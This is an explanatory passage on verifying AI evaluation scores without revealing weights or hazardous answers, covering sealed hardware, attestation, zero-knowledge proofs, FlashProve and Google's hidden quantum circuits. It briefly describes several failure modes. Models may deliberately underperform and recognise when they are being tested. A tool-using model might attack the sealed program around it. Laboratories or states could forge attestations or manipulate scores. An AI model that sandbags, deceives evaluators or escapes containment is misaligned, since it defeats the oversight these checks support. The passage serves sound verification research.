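A commitment fixes the transcripts but doesn't show that the named model produced them. A laboratory can show this by running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that keeps even the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it loaded. An inspector who trusts the hardware can then accept a score without seeing the weights, the questions or the answers.

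### The seal and the signature

The administrator of an ordinary computer can read anything in its memory. In a trusted execution environment, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that it creates when the environment starts and destroys when the environment stops, so the administrator finds only scrambled data. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, the hardware also disables debugging features inside the environment, which an operator could otherwise use to watch or change the running program. Early versions had room only for small, specially written programs. Current Intel and AMD processors can protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Nvidia's H100 chip has a matching mode for AI models, and the chip and the processor encrypt whatever passes between them.

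Attestation relies on the same hash functions as commitments. While the machine starts up, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control, and the chip folds each hash into a running value called the measurement:

new measurement = H(old measurement, H(next layer))

Changing any layer changes the final value. The chip signs that value with a private key derived from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

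A measurement is useful only if someone knows which program produces it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) recommend publishing the source code along with a build process that gives exactly the same file every time. An inspector can then build the program independently, compute the expected measurement and compare it with the reported one. One honest person can expose a substituted program by publishing the mismatch. However, the processor's own lowest-level software is closed, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for that part.

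An attestation also doesn't show that the program does what the parties want. The security company Trail of Bits audited a WhatsApp feature that processes private messages in trusted execution environments and found several flaws that broke its privacy protections, all of which Meta has fixed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that any input the hardware doesn't measure can become a vulnerability. For example, if an unmeasured settings file limits the length of answers, the laboratory could lower the limit, cut off most answers before they reached the relevant content, and obtain a genuine signature on a low score.

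### A sealed run, step by step

If the laboratory in the example had planned for this before its biology test, the run could have gone as follows:

1. The laboratory, the test's owner and the inspector agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions, marks the answers and releases the score. Each of them reads the code and works out the expected measurement. Nobody has yet revealed a secret.
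2. The machine's operator starts the program in a sealed environment, where it creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. Everyone can see the public key, but the private key never leaves.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the public key and a nonce from each party. The nonces show that the report is new and not a copy of an old one. All the parties see this report, and each checks it separately.
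4. The laboratory encrypts the weights so that only the sealed program can read them, and the test's owner does the same with the questions and answer key. The operator can see how much data arrives, but not what it says. The program checks the weights and questions against the commitments that their owners made earlier.
5. The model answers the questions. Nobody sees the answers, although the operator can still observe the timing and which areas of memory the program uses.
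6. The program marks the answers, and the hardware signs a final report that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the program. The parties see the score and the hashes.
7. The inspector checks the signature, and the environment shuts down and destroys its memory key.

The laboratory may object to the first step because its code for running the model contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues suggest letting the laboratory black out the sensitive parts. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden code uses only operations from an agreed list, such as arithmetic, none of which can send data out of the environment.

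### Attestable Audits and its successors

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of this procedure built by researchers at the University of Cambridge. The auditor and the model's owner load their encrypted material into a sealed environment, which runs the test and publishes a single aggregate result, with its attestation, in a public log. The owner can then serve the model to users from another sealed environment, which first checks that the weights match the log. Users can therefore confirm that the model they are using is the one that was tested.

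The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could use only ordinary processors and had little memory. Schnabl and colleagues therefore chose a small model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and compressed it to 4 bits per parameter. Another sealed program can do the compression and sign a statement linking the two versions. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered academic multiple-choice questions, summarisation and toxic replies. None of the tests covered dangerous capabilities. The compressed model got 51.4% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a graphics chip. That difference would matter in a hazardous evaluation, because a weakened copy's score could understate what the original can do even if the attestation is genuine.

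Generating 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on the graphics chip, $2.61 on an ordinary processor with no enclave, and $5.80 in the enclave. Switching from the graphics chip to the ordinary processor multiplied the cost by about 22, and adding the enclave slightly more than doubled it, to about 48 times the graphics chip's cost. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second. At that speed, the 20 million tokens in the biology example would take about four months and cost about $1,160, even with a model this small. The graphics chip would need little more than a day.

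Newer hardware has removed most of this penalty. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips in a sealed environment. Sealing slowed ordinary text generation by 6.7%, according to a post from Tinfoil, which supplied the platform (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*).

The first test with real secrets on both sides was the 2026 evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A 2024 trial run by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined had used only public material, namely the old GPT-2 model and a few biology questions. It took under two hours once everything was in place, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). For the Gemini test, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute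 (AVERI) used prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects including chemical, biological and nuclear hazards and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of prompts.

Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge the pilot's limits. Replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open code would have been too much work, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting everything. Outsiders could not exactly reproduce the operating system's builds. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so Google supplied the model, the data centre and the check on the data centre. This is probably good enough to keep test questions from leaking into training data by accident, which was the pilot's main purpose, but a rival government would need much stronger assurance.

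The pilot's main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. *Cove*, a 2026 framework, could reduce some of that work. Earlier systems needed a custom protocol for each new combination of parties, secrets and trust assumptions. Cove instead offers reusable attested steps that several parties who don't trust each other can combine into a longer audit. Its developers have released the code and run one complete workflow, a confidential benchmark on Intel hardware. They also show how the same steps could form a bilateral check of capabilities, which is closer to what two rival states would need.

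Sharing one sealed environment also creates a risk that one party's program will copy another's data. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a design with explicit, verifiable rules for how the programs may interact and what they may release.

### What may leave the sealed environment

The seal does little good if the program inside releases the transcripts. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff assessed them. Under the same arrangement in the biology example, the graders would learn any dangerous methods the model had produced.

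The parties can prevent this by fixing in advance what the program may release. *Auditor in a Box*, a post about an experimental auditing tool, describes an output filter that limits each run to releasing one bit, whatever goes wrong inside. The full score in the example carries at most 13.3 bits, and a score rounded to a whole percentage carries at most 6.7. Limiting the output also protects the laboratory, because a model of 100 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fills 800 billion bits, far too many to smuggle out through test scores.

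These limits apply to each run, so the parties also have to limit the number of runs. An inspector who could choose new questions freely might submit claims about a dangerous procedure one at a time and learn from each score whether the model's answer agreed with the claim. Registering a test plan in advance would prevent this.

The inspector can't tell from a score alone whether the model refused, misunderstood the question, or gave a good answer that the program marked wrong. Releasing separate counts of correct answers, refusals and other failures would restore some of this information and raise the maximum only to 25.6 bits. Free-form answers are harder to mark by fixed rules, though an AI reader inside the sealed environment might be able to mark them.

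Evaluators also can't tell from a score whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception and similar behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals because models can recognise when they are being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also argue that evaluators need to look inside a model to find hidden risks.

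*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, would provide that access through a standard interface that exposes signals from the model's internal computations but not its weights. A controlled export process would restrict what evaluators could take away. They could look for suppressed abilities, or for hazardous knowledge that the developer had tried and failed to remove. The proposal describes three ways of setting up the facility, each of which requires the parties to trust different people. The underlying hardware is ready for use, according to the proposal, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

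Pour Demain's trial suggests that speed won't be the obstacle. With tools attached to copy out the model's internal activity, sealing slowed GLM-5.1 by 33.4%. Nearly all the extra delay arose because the tools made the processor send instructions to the AI chips one at a time over an encrypted link, and better software could avoid some of it. Deciding which signals are safe to export may be harder. Internal activity contains far more information than a score, and nobody can easily tell by looking at it whether it encodes part of a dangerous answer.

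### When the laboratory's own state controls the hardware

Chip makers designed trusted execution environments largely for customers who rent computers from a cloud provider. As Trask and colleagues explain, the customer is safe unless the provider and the chip maker collude. Under an international agreement, the laboratory may own the machine, and its government may have power over both the laboratory and the chip maker. The two parties whose collusion would defeat the protection could then already be on the same side.

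Physical possession of the machine is itself a serious problem. In 2025 academic researchers with physical access to current server processors recovered protected data from them. AMD (2025) does not plan a fix, because its design never covered physical attacks, and Intel (2025) takes the same position. That policy is reasonable for a cloud provider's locked and guarded building, but a laboratory could work on its own machine undisturbed for months. An attacker may not need to open the machine. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research which found that a malicious operator could infer some protected data from outside the protected environment. Intel says that careful programming inside the environment can prevent this.

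Forgery may be a worse danger than eavesdropping. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers the origin of the signing keys the hardest part of the hardware to accept. Anyone who holds a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, could sign an attestation for a run that never took place, without having the chip. A state that made its chip maker certify one extra key could therefore claim any score it liked. The signature would pass every check, and reading the source code would not reveal the fraud.

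Where the machine is kept determines what the parties lose if the seal fails. A laboratory that houses the machine could read the secret questions and perhaps fake the result, while an inspector that houses it could copy the weights, which would give a rival the dangerous model.

A genuine attestation also covers only one sealed environment, and the same computer can host others unknown to the inspector. Gloria Z estimates that 1% of a data centre with 10,000 AI chips could reach the draft agreement's prohibited 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. A hidden second run of the biology test would need far less computation.

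### Proposed remedies and their readiness

Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties can run the same test on hardware from several makers. If American and Chinese chips both signed the same result, a forger would need power over both manufacturers. This may become possible, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists China's Huawei alongside Nvidia, Google and the British company Graphcore among the firms that have built sealed computing for AI chips or announced plans for it. But both machines would then hold the weights and questions, and a break in either would expose them. For a hazardous model, that added risk may outweigh the benefit of a more trustworthy score.

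The parties could also put the machine on a neutral site. The draft agreement already lets the technical body test models in its own facilities, and inspectors from both sides could watch the installation and guard the building. They could pick the chips at random from ordinary commercial stock, so that the manufacturer wouldn't know which ones to alter. This needs no new technology and makes secret physical tampering much harder, but the laboratory would have to send its encrypted weights to a building it doesn't control, and the manufacturer would still hold the keys.

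A more ambitious approach is to design new hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes enclosing each AI chip, its memory and a second, simpler processor in a tamper-proof case. The second processor would monitor everything that entered or left the chip and could sign claims about it, including the result of an evaluation. If anyone interfered with the case, the device would erase its secrets, including the signing key, and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The design would be open to inspection, and the states involved would monitor the supply chain. This is still a proposal, and although its authors are confident that some version is feasible, several technical problems are unsolved and early versions may have to compromise on security.

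*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping the trusted component separate from the AI chip, which would avoid slowing the chip down. Open designs for security chips exist. Gloria Z notes that some are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks, though outsiders still can't see much of how factories make the chips.

Scher and Thiergart estimated that sealed evaluations for international verification were one to four years away. They said new chips might be necessary, because it was unclear how well existing ones would withstand a determined attacker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still finds a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. Existing hardware is probably adequate for a company and an auditor who both trust the same cloud provider. Two rival states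 would be unwise to rely on that hardware alone, but they might reasonably use it at a site they guard jointly.

### The biology test inside the seal

If the hardware is sound and the program is correct, a sealed run would establish four of the six parts of the laboratory's claim: the model, the test, the fact that the run took place, and the score. It would not rule out other runs or earlier training, and it would not show that the test measured the right ability.

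The run repeats the hazard, because the model again writes thousands of correct answers about hazardous biology. But the answers exist only in encrypted memory, and nobody receives a copy of the model or learns the methods, so the check need not rebuild or spread the dangerous capability. The program can delete the transcripts when it finishes, which avoids the long-term storage that a commitment requires. If the parties expect a dispute, they can keep the transcripts encrypted instead. *Auditor in a Box* describes a way to store records so that only the same program on the same chip can open them. The inspector could then return with another agreed question, though the laboratory would still have to guard a dangerous archive.

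The seal that keeps outsiders from looking in may not contain a model that tries to get out. This matters more for hacking tests, in which the model has tools and might attack the program around it. Trask and colleagues speculate that such tampering would change the measurement and halt the machine. But Gloria Z points out that measurements taken at launch don't necessarily reflect what happens later, so the parties would need additional safeguards during the test.

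The hardware cannot authenticate a run that the laboratory has already finished on an ordinary machine, because it signs only what it does at the time and has no record of earlier work outside the seal. The laboratory could load its 10,000 old transcripts into a sealed environment and have a program mark them. The signature would prove that those transcripts match the published root and earn 62%, but a human or another model could still have written them. To prove where the answers came from, the laboratory would have to rerun the test under seal, using the model it had committed to. If nothing had changed, the two scores would usually differ by less than about 1.3 percentage points, so a second score of 55% would need an explanation.

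## Proving a result without showing it

Unlike sealed hardware, zero-knowledge proofs do not require anyone to trust the maker of a chip. Under some conditions, they can also cover a run that has already finished. The laboratory does a long calculation on its secret records to produce a file, called the proof. Anyone can then run a checking program on that file to confirm a stated fact about the records without learning anything else about them.

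### A map in three colours

A puzzle shows how this is possible. Suppose a laboratory says it can colour a certain map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Many maps have no such colouring, and on a large map it can be extremely hard to find one. The laboratory wants to convince an inspector that it has a colouring without giving it away, so the two of them repeat the following round many times:

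1. The laboratory takes its colouring and swaps the colours at random, so that, for example, every red country becomes blue and every blue one becomes red.
2. It publishes a commitment to the colour of each country, using a new nonce each time.
3. The inspector picks one border.
4. The laboratory opens the commitments for the countries on either side, and the inspector checks that the two colours differ.

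If the laboratory has no valid colouring, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides. On a map with 20 borders, the inspector has at least a 1 in 20 chance of picking such a border in each round. The laboratory's chance of passing 400 rounds is therefore at most (19/20)⁴⁰⁰, or about 1 in 800 million.

A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties, and the puzzle has all of them. Completeness means an honest prover always convinces the checker. Soundness means a prover with a false claim almost never does. Zero knowledge means the checker learns only that the claim is true. In each round the inspector sees two different colours chosen at random, and anyone could have written those down without knowing the colouring. Because the laboratory swaps the colours every time, the inspector can't work out the colouring from many rounds.

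The puzzle has wide uses because mathematicians can translate any claim of the form "I have a secret record that this program accepts" into a map that has a three-colouring exactly when such a record exists. The map for a large language model would be impractically large, so practical systems use algebra instead, but they still combine commitments with random challenges.

In the puzzle, the inspector has to be there to choose the borders. The Fiat–Shamir heuristic removes that need. The laboratory hashes its commitments and uses the hash to select the borders. It can't predict the hash until it has fixed the commitments, so a single file can convince every signatory, including those who took no part. However, a dishonest laboratory can now retry in private until the hash selects borders that don't reveal the cheating. A computer can easily make 800 million attempts, so these systems are typically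 designed so that a forger would need about 2¹²⁸. A proof of this kind that is also short and quick to check is called a zkSNARK.

### Turning a test score into arithmetic

For the biology test, the laboratory would prove this statement: the model behind commitment *c* gives these answers, and the marking program scores them 6,200. The inspector has *c*, the root of the transcripts, the commitment to the questions and answer key, the marking program and the score. The laboratory proves that it has secret weights *W*, questions *x*, answers *y* and an answer key *k* that match those commitments and satisfy two conditions:

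yᵢ = f(W, xᵢ, rᵢ) for every attempt i from 1 to 10,000

M(x₁, y₁, k) + … + M(x₁₀₀₀₀, y₁₀₀₀₀, k) = 6,200

Here *f* is the procedure for running the model, *r* is the random number used in an attempt, and *M* is the marking program, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

The laboratory can choose anything that the statement leaves open. If the statement does not fix the full prompt, the laboratory could add a hidden instruction to answer badly, and the proof of a low score would still be valid. A language model also usually picks each token partly by chance, so a laboratory that chose its own random numbers could keep trying new ones until it got the answers it wanted. The inspector should therefore supply part of each random number after the laboratory has committed to the model.

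Whoever makes the proof must know all the secret information it uses. This is awkward when the test's owner withholds the answer key from AI companies, as SecureBio does for its private tests. The owner could share the key after the model's answers are fixed, but would then have to retire those questions.

Running a model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, with some rounding and a few more complicated functions in between. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, describes how to turn these steps into equations for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so Wang first converts the model's parameters to whole numbers. The proof then checks the results of the multiplications with a random test, which avoids most of the computation they would otherwise require.

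For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) takes eight multiplications and gives the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). To test that result, choose a number, say 10, and use its powers to pack the four entries into one:

19 + 22 × 10 + 43 × 100 + 50 × 1,000 = 54,539

Pack the columns of the first matrix and the rows of the second in the same way. The first column becomes 1 + 3 × 100 = 301 and the first row becomes 5 + 6 × 10 = 65, while the other pair becomes 402 and 87. Then

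301 × 65 + 402 × 87 = 54,539

The two totals match, and the test needed only two multiplications between secret numbers instead of eight. The saving grows with the size of the matrices. For an *a* × *n* matrix multiplied by an *n* × *b* matrix, the work inside the proof grows with *an* + *nb* instead of *anb*. A wrong result could pass for a few choices of the packing number, but the risk is negligible because the number comes from an enormous range and the laboratory learns it only after committing to its matrices.

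Other steps use the fact that an answer is often easier to check than to find. To prove that 7 is the square root of 50, rounded down, the laboratory only has to show that 7² is no more than 50 and 8² is more than 50. Another set of equations ties every matrix of weights to the published hash, so the laboratory can't substitute a smaller model. Wang proves small pieces of the calculation separately and merges the proofs in pairs until one remains. The size of this final proof doesn't depend on the size of the model.

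### From small models to large ones

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration that such proofs could support claims about a test score. The team's software takes a model in a standard file format, builds the matching equations, and makes a proof for each test item. They used it on small image classifiers, simple statistical models, and nanoGPT, a small language model built to replicate GPT-2, which they tested with a sample of programming problems. The language model needed a separate proof for every token, but because the text already existed, many computers could make these proofs at the same time.

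The proofs can be published in two ways. The simplest is to publish them all together, which took less than 100 megabytes for a test of handwritten digits, but this shows everyone the model's answers. The alternative is to publish only the score, with one more proof that all the others are valid. This takes more computation and requires somebody to audit the code that calculates the score, but it is the only acceptable option of the two for a hazardous test.

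The computation needed for proofs has since fallen very quickly. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that needed 150 seconds per token on one processor core. It also gives an early figure from Attestable, a start-up that announced its system in August 2026. Earlier systems had proved only a single token or parts of the calculation, according to *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026). DeepProve covers the whole reply by checking the finished text instead of reproducing the token-by-token writing inside the proof. VerInf, an open-source system, handled a model with 400 billion parameters, but its proof for 1,000 tokens filled 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours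 to check, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026).

The last column below applies each reported speed to the 20 million tokens of the biology test. The systems ran on different machines and proved somewhat different things, so the comparison is rough.

| System | Model | Reported speed | Time for 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 preprint | Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 150 seconds per token on one processor core | 95 years |
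| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours on a small Nvidia DGX Spark computer | 33 years |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | 161 days |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second on one H100 | 4.4 days |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens a second on one H100 | 2.1 days |

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype Anthropic built with researchers from several other institutions, including the Swiss university EPFL and MIT. FlashProve lets a company publish a commitment to a model and later prove that a particular reply came from that model. Anthropic suggests uses including detecting when a cheaper model has been substituted and checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

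The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning many of its layers contain a large number of alternative parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. According to 孙, each of these layers uses one of 128 experts plus one that is always active, so about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters are active at a time. The proof covers only the active parameters. It also has to show that the model used the right experts, without revealing which ones.

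The prover first encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this takes about 39 minutes and that the commitment can be used for around 16 million requests. For each request, the prover then records the multiplications, rounding and other operations that lead from the prompt to the reply, and proves that they follow the rules and use the committed weights. One H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough, because the weights stay in the host computer's memory and the chip loads them a section at a time.

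Anthropic used a public version of Maverick with 4-bit weights and converted it to integer arithmetic. Each request filled a window of 1,024 tokens, the longest FlashProve accepts. One request took about 58 seconds to prove, or 17.6 tokens a second. A batch of 24 took about 223 seconds, or 110 tokens a second, because the requests could share some of the work. Larger batches are only slightly faster. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 123 tokens a second for a batch of 64, which the project's guide calls unreliable on chips with this much memory.

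The figure of 110 counts every token in the window, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only the first output token after the prompt and confirmed that the model had ranked it highest. 孙 reports that checking every token of the reply did not measurably increase proving time. But the speed was only 39.1 tokens a second when counting just those reply tokens, because the prompts took up nearly two-thirds of each window.

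Anthropic's estimate that proving takes 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time uses the time needed to read the same requests as its baseline. The team measured this by running the same model, in a different number format, on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Per chip, proving took about 72 times as long as reading for a batch of 24, and about 94 times as long when compared with vLLM under its heaviest tested load. Reading takes less GPU time than writing because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another. The multiple would probably be lower if proving were compared with originally writing a long answer.

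A proof takes up about 19 megabytes. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, and requires neither a GPU nor the weights.

### The biology test at FlashProve's speed

At 110 tokens a second, one H100 would need about 51 hours to generate proofs for the laboratory's 20 million tokens, assuming that this count includes the questions and that the transcripts fill the windows. If the 20 million tokens were all answers, and prompts took up as much room as they did in Anthropic's test, it would need about 142 hours. The 51-hour run would produce roughly 19,500 proofs totalling about 370 gigabytes. An inspector with 24 processor threads could check them in about five hours by running a separate proof on each thread, if running them in parallel didn't slow them down.

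FlashProve couldn't do this job in its present form, because the transcripts are about 2,000 tokens long and its limit is 1,024. The laboratory can't cut each transcript in half, since the end of an answer depends on its beginning. The measured speed also might not hold for a longer window. A model like Maverick compares tokens with earlier ones, and in the ordinary design this work grows with the square of the length. The slowdown could be modest at 2,000 tokens and severe in a test where the model reasons or uses tools for 100,000. Attestable's figure in the table is more encouraging because it applies to a window of about 16,000 tokens, though for a smaller model.

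Proving time depends mainly on the number of active parameters. A model with 100 billion active parameters per token would take about six times as long as Maverick, or roughly 300 to 830 hours on one H100. Each transcript can be proved separately, so 100 chips could finish in three to eight hours. Even if a frontier model needed several times more computing time, a large AI company could easily afford it for one test.

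The harder problem is that FlashProve hides the model's weights and internal calculations but not the prompts and replies. It was designed for customers checking replies to their own prompts, who already have both. An inspector who used it on the biology test would need all 10,000 transcripts, which would spread the knowledge that the check should protect.

Somebody would have to add the final proof that South and colleagues describe, which checks the others and releases only the score. This would mean turning FlashProve's checking program into equations too. Checking 19,500 proofs takes about 114 hours on a single thread, and proving a calculation normally takes far more computation than doing it. Designers might do better to treat the questions and answers as secrets from the start and include the marking in the original proof. Both approaches are possible in theory, but the published speeds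 don't include the extra work.

### Finished runs and new runs

A laboratory can let the model answer at normal speed and prove the answers later from a saved record, an approach South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". FlashProve works this way, using separate hardware.

This works for an old run only if the laboratory committed to the model before it saw the questions. Otherwise it could write 10,000 false answers, train a model to give them, commit to that model, and produce a valid proof. The laboratory must also have saved the random numbers and run the model in arithmetic that the proof can reproduce exactly. Companies usually run models with rounded decimal numbers, and small differences in rounding occasionally change which token scores highest. One changed token can alter the rest of an answer. South and colleagues suggest accepting outputs that match within set bounds, but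 the inspector would have to make sure that a different answer could not also fall within those bounds.

A laboratory that hadn't prepared would have to test an integer version of the model and prove the new run. This would generate another set of hazardous answers, whereas proving the old run only recalculates existing ones. The new score would also measure the integer version, which might do worse than the original, as Schnabl and colleagues' compressed model did.

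The proof shows that the committed model gives these answers to these questions. It does not show when the transcripts existed, so the laboratory needs the published root for that. The proof also does not cover other runs. 孙 points out that regulators could demand proofs of all the work a company said its chips had done over some period, but that the company could still have trained another model at the same time. The laboratory's claim that it did no training would therefore remain unproved.

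The commitment stays useful after the test. If the laboratory later proves that replies to ordinary users come from the model behind *c*, the inspector knows that the score applies to the model in use. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes such proofs as technically feasible with current methods. To reduce the computation, an inspector could ask for proofs of only some replies, or use checks that cover part of each calculation.

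### Claims that a program can mark

The method requires a marking rule that a computer can follow, such as checking for an exact match or testing whether a software exploit works. To prove that it has an exploit, the laboratory would first agree with the inspector on a simulated computer running an exact copy of the target software, and on what counts as success, for example that the software releases a private file. The laboratory would then prove that it knows an input that achieves this, without revealing the input. Google has used a zero-knowledge proof for a dangerous result that it did not publish.

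Such a proof would show that the exploit works, but not that a model found it. To show that a model found it, the laboratory would need to add a proof of the model's calculations. If the model used tools, such as a web search, this second proof would cover what the model did with the search results but not whether the results were genuine.

No program can determine whether a laboratory protocol for growing a virus would work, and an expert's opinion that it probably would is not a calculation. The expert could mark the answers and sign the list of marks, and the laboratory could prove that the signed marks add up to 6,200. But everyone would have to trust the expert, who would also learn whatever the answers contain.

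An AI system could act as the marker, because it is a program. The parties could commit to a marking model in advance, compare its marks with those of human experts on harmless protocols, and require a proof that it gave the stated marks to the hidden answers. Proving the marker's work would take additional computation. The proof would also show only which marks the model gave, and a laboratory that could practise against the marker might train its own model to write answers that the marker misjudges.

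A failure to find something can also be proved this way if the claim is narrow enough. 孙 reports Anthropic's example of proving that a model used at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a software update and found none. A superficial search of the same length would also satisfy that claim, so the inspector would still need to see the prompts.

### Keeping the secrets on one side

The laboratory has to handle all the dangerous material to make a proof. Its machines need the weights, the questions and the answers in readable form throughout the calculation, and they produce a record of the model's internal workings far more detailed than the transcripts. The laboratory has to guard that record and then destroy it.

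The inspector needs only the commitments, the agreed programs, the score and the proof. If the proof hides the questions and answers, none of these would help anyone make a weapon, except through whatever the score itself reveals. The laboratory could send the same file to every signatory, and a rival state could check it on its own computers with a program written by its own experts, without sending anyone to the site or relying on American chips. The check wouldn't rebuild the model or spread its methods, and if the laboratory had prepared the run in advance, it wouldn't generate new hazardous answers either.

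All of this depends on the software being correct. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve, and that the team wrote the main security guarantees as machine-checked proofs because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. They used Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument. Pogorelec explains that the release includes two checking programs, a fast one for everyday use and a slow one written in Lean, and that both gave the same result on every test proof. But the team doesn't guarantee that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

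The program that makes the proofs has no such formal guarantees. That wouldn't help a dishonest laboratory, because a faulty proof should fail the check whatever program produced it. But secrecy depends on the proving program. A mistake in it could produce a valid proof that also leaked part of a hazardous answer, and the laboratory would send that proof to every signatory.

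## The Google case: a dangerous result proved but not published

On 31 March 2026 Google announced that a future quantum computer could break a common kind of encryption with fewer resources than experts had thought. It withheld the method and published zero-knowledge proofs that the method existed. Although the result concerned quantum computing rather than an AI evaluation, this is the best real test so far of proving a dangerous finding while keeping it secret. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), earlier work had mostly tried such proofs on security flaws that had already been reported.

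### Why Google hid the circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, private messages, electronic passports, and payments in Bitcoin and Ethereum. A user picks a secret number and adds a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times to get a public key. Ordinary computers can easily calculate the public key from the secret number, but they can't practically recover the secret number from the public key. A large enough quantum computer could, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994.

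Nobody has built such a machine. Its size depends on the number of logical qubits, error-corrected units that each combine hundreds of physical qubits. Bischoff's Scientific American article *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* gives the record as of July 2026 as just under 100. The running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation. The fastest earlier design needed about 200 million gates and more than 2,200 logical qubits. Google reported one design with at most 90 million gates and 1,200 logical qubits, and another with at most 70 million gates and 1,450 logical qubits.

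The improvement came from Craig Gidney, a Google researcher. He had published similar work openly before, but this time he met objections, and the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise (Gidney, 2026, *The French have the Quantum Circuits*). The concern was that some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their encryption before quantum computers arrived, and details of an attack might then help attackers more than defenders.

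Babbush and colleagues explain why Google didn't stay silent. People who overestimate the resources an attack needs may put off switching to encryption that quantum computers can't break. An unsupported warning could also do damage, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence. Babbush and colleagues compare their approach to the delayed disclosure of software flaws. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, add that Google consulted the US government, and urge other research teams to do the same.

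### What the proofs established

Most of the work in Shor's algorithm is adding points on the curve, so Google's proof covers only that step. Google proved that it has a quantum circuit (a sequence of quantum operations) that matches a published hash, uses at most 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million operations in total, and adds points correctly on 9,024 random inputs. A separate proof covers a circuit with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

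An ordinary computer can simulate circuits of this type. Google therefore wrote a program that reads the secret circuit, hashes it, runs it on the test inputs, and counts the qubits and gates. The proof shows that this program accepted the circuit. Google couldn't choose easy inputs, because the program uses the Fiat–Shamir heuristic to derive them from the circuit.

The number 9,024 comes from a short calculation. A circuit that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass every test with a probability of at most

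(1 − 0.01)⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰

Somebody would therefore have to try an impossible number of faulty circuits before one passed. The circuit doesn't have to be perfect, since an error rate of 1% would make the whole attack fail at most about 1% of the time.

### What the proofs left open

The proofs don't cover the complete attack. That takes 28 point additions, each with some extra gates for looking up values in a table:

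28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 81 million

This is within the 90 million that Google announced. The calculation uses standard methods, so other specialists can check it without seeing the circuit.

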